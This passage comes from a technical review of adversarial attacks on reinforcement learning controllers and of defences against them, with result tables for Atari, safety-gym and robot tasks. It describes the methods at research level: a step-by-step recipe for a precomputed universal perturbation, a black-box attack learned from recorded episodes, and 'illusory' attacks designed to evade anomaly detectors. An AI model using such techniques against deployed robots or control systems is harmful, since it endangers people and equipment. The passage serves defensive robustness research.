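This limit can soon stop having any effect. With a budget of 0.05, a starting limit of 0.01 and $\alpha=0.1$, an attacker that always uses the full budget sees its limit rise by 0.005 per step. After 18 steps it can change the perturbation by up to 0.1, the full width of the box, so it is no more restricted than a standard attacker.

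Like WocaR-RL, TCRL uses convex relaxation to find the actions an attacker could cause, and learns a worst-case value from them. In TCRL, this value is a safety cost. (It is defined as the highest cost over those actions, but the printed training target uses the lowest, presumably by mistake.) To make rewards harder for an attacker to predict, TCRL adds two constraints, which keep rewards at successive steps from becoming strongly correlated and limit sudden changes in their distribution.

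The table gives the average safety cost per episode, first under an attack that raises the cost with no link between steps, then under the linked attack. The agents labelled "Adversarial" trained against the unlinked attack.

| Task | No defence | Adversarial | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 76.4 / 75.4 | 8.6 / 25.3 | 15.6 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 10.6 / 241.5 | 4.6 / 29.3 | 6.6 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 25.6 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 2.8 | 7.6 / 2.4 |
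| Car-Run | 282 / 30.8 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.2 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the linked attack on every task, and its cost under MAD was zero. But the unlinked attack harmed it more than the linked one on all four tasks, so the linked attack, which Xu and colleagues call the worst case, was not the worst for their own agents. Measured by each agent's highest cost under any of the attacks, TCRL did better than adversarial training on the two Ball tasks and worse on the two Car tasks.

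The linked attack also aims to lower the reward, but TCRL earned 900 under it on Car-Run and 760 without an attack, so at least that half of the attack failed. The paper's largest claimed improvement, a cost reduction of up to 190.77 times, comes from comparing TCRL's cost of 0.18 on this task with the 34.52 of an agent trained on random noise. The adversarially trained agent's cost was 0.36.

Xu and colleagues did not include an agent trained with the SA regulariser.

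### Perturbations computed in advance

A gradient attack takes time to compute, and the game or robot keeps running in the meantime. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) timed the attacks on Pong. Their DQN agent needed about 0.4 milliseconds to choose an action, and FGSM needed 1.3 milliseconds to compute a perturbation, so they called FGSM too slow for real time. That conclusion is debatable because the agent makes a decision only every 67 milliseconds. An attacker who can delay each frame by a millisecond or so could still use FGSM. Attacks that need hundreds of gradient steps would probably be too slow.

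Tekgul and Marchal avoid the problem by computing one universal perturbation beforehand and adding it to everything the agent sees:

1. Record one episode and keep the states in which the agent's preference between actions is stronger than average.
2. Go through these states with the current pattern added. Wherever the agent still takes its usual action, find the smallest extra change that makes it take another, add that change to the pattern and clip the result to the budget.
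3. Repeat until the pattern changes the action in 95 per cent of the states, or a limit on the number of passes is reached.

Computing the pattern took about 36 seconds for Pong, or 138 seconds for a version that adds the same pattern to each of the four stacked frames. Adding the finished pattern during play took 0.027 milliseconds. The attacker still needs the agent's weights to compute the pattern.

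The version with a separate pattern for each frame more than halved the scores of undefended Atari agents in every experiment once the budget reached 0.004, about one grey level. A single fixed pattern can also mislead an agent in many situations. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related 2022 finding by Korkmaz that agents share similar directions of weakness even across different games.

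Tekgul and Marchal also attacked the SA-DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released. The table compares FGSM, recomputed for every frame, with the most harmful of three precomputed patterns. Scores are averages over ten episodes.

| Budget | Pong, FGSM | Pong, precomputed | Freeway, FGSM | Freeway, precomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 21 | 21 | 30 | 30 |
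| 0.02 | −14.6 | −21 | 29.8 | 29.4 |
| 0.05 | −21 | −21 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

These agents trained with a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. They lost nothing at two and a half times that budget, but at five times that budget the Pong agent lost nearly every point. Oikarinen and colleagues had found the same sudden failure with PGD at a similar budget, so the failure doesn't depend on the kind of attack.

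The score fell less on Freeway, where FGSM and the precomputed patterns both reduced it to about 21. That is close to the score of the agent from Oikarinen and colleagues that seemed to ignore the traffic. The attacked SA-DQN agent may also have been walking forward regardless of the cars, in which case a stronger attack of this kind would barely lower its score further.

Tekgul and Marchal report robot results for PPO agents but not for SA-PPO agents. Their patterns lower the $V$ estimate, a criterion that Zhang and colleagues had already shown to be weak.

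### An attack that learns from recordings

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, take away the attacker's access to the agent. Their attacker has no weights and may not try out observations on the agent beforehand. It has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task in which to practise, and it builds three models from them:

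- **A stand-in agent**, trained by reinforcement learning in the practice environment.
- **A danger score**, a network that learns to tell the states in the recordings from those that the stand-in visits. The attacker never sees the true safety cost, and assumes that states which the safe agent avoids are more likely to be dangerous.
- **A model of motion**, which predicts the next observation from the present one and an action.

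At each time step, the attacker runs 25 iterations of PGD on these models to search for a false observation that would make the stand-in take an action leading to a high danger score. It then shows that observation to the real agent and relies on the agent to react similarly.

In four of the five simulated tasks, the attack raised the average safety cost from at most 1.2 to between 55 and 257 at the largest budgets shown. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, it rose from 0.01 to 11.9. The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. The reward was a poor warning sign of this harm. On DroneRun, it rose from 829 to 964 as the attacker's budget grew, while the safety cost rose from 9 to 256.

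The recordings can come from an agent other than the target. With recordings of a different safe agent on the same task, the median attack cost was 1.03 times the cost with recordings of the target itself.

Fan and colleagues tested the SA regulariser directly, using defended agents released with an earlier study. The table gives the safety cost per episode at a budget of 0.10, averaged over 50 episodes.

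| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against a reward-raising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against a cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| On random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| SA regulariser, basic version | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| SA regulariser, "klmc" version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| SA regulariser, "klmr" version | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

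All three versions of the penalty reduced the cost wherever Fan and colleagues could test them, but training under attack did not reliably reduce it. The best version's cost of 0.8 overstates its security, because an attacker with access to the agent's own gradients raised the cost to 7.5.

The regularised agents also had lower returns without an attack. On DroneRun their return was 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended agent, and Fan and colleagues excluded one regularised agent on that task because its return was close to zero. DroneRun counts speeding as a safety violation, so an agent that hardly moves will seldom incur a cost, whatever it observes. Some of the protection may therefore come from slowness. On CarRun, undefended agents trained with a different algorithm happened to drive more slowly, and they had zero cost at budgets up to 0.10. Comparing regularised and ordinary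 agents at equal speeds would separate the effect of regularisation from that of slowness.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot with an undefended controller on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under their attack and in none under random noise of the same size. Its software condensed the camera image and speed readings into 130 numbers, and the attack changed those numbers. An attacker would therefore have to break into the software and could not just put a sticker in front of the lens.

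### False observations that look normal

All these attackers limit the size of the perturbation, partly so that nobody notices it. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, instead limit how detectable the attack is. An illusory attack keeps the distribution of the agent's whole observation and action sequences close, in KL divergence, to the distribution in ordinary episodes. A minimal-divergence attack also uses KL divergence, but measures it between action distributions.

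A false observation can then differ greatly from the true state, provided that it fits a plausible sequence of events. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that robust training can be ineffective against attacks that change observations this much, and they recommend better anomaly detectors and protection of the sensors. Tekgul and Marchal built a simple detector that compares how often each action follows another with the pattern in normal play. It detected all five of their attacks on Pong, but none of these attacks tried to keep the agent's behaviour looking normal.

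### Can a penalty for one box help outside it?

An attacker with less time, less access or less freedom between steps still chooses perturbations from the same box. The SA regulariser targets the whole box however the attacker searches it, and an action certificate holds for a precomputed pattern or a slow drift as well as for PGD. This is good reason to expect the regulariser to help against these attackers. Fan and colleagues report results consistent with this, although they tested only one agent per task and defence.

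Outside the training box there is no guarantee, but some protection can carry over. Suppose the Q-value of a DQN agent's best action is 5 higher than that of the next best on the true frame, and each grey level of perturbation can reduce this lead by 1.5. After three levels the lead can be as low as 0.5, and after five it can reach −2.5, which changes the agent's action. If many frames have similar leads, the score stays perfect and then collapses, as it did on Pong. The SA hinge does nothing to prevent this, because its margin applies only to the training box. A robot's torque can change more gradually than a DQN agent's choice of action. On Hopper, SA-PPO's reward under MAD fell by less than a third when the attacker's budget rose to twice the training budget.

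Training on a larger box would make the agent withstand larger perturbations, but it can't cover the changes that Korkmaz made. A box wide enough to contain a one-pixel shift of the Pong ball would also let the attacker erase the ball, and an agent that acts the same way throughout such a box has to ignore the screen. The theory behind the SA regulariser allows any set of false observations, so one could instead penalise the agent for acting differently on a frame and its shifted, rotated or brightened copies. None of these studies trained an agent that way. Such training would not stop an illusory attacker with a large budget, because that attacker can present a normal observation from a different state, and a useful agent must act differently in different states.
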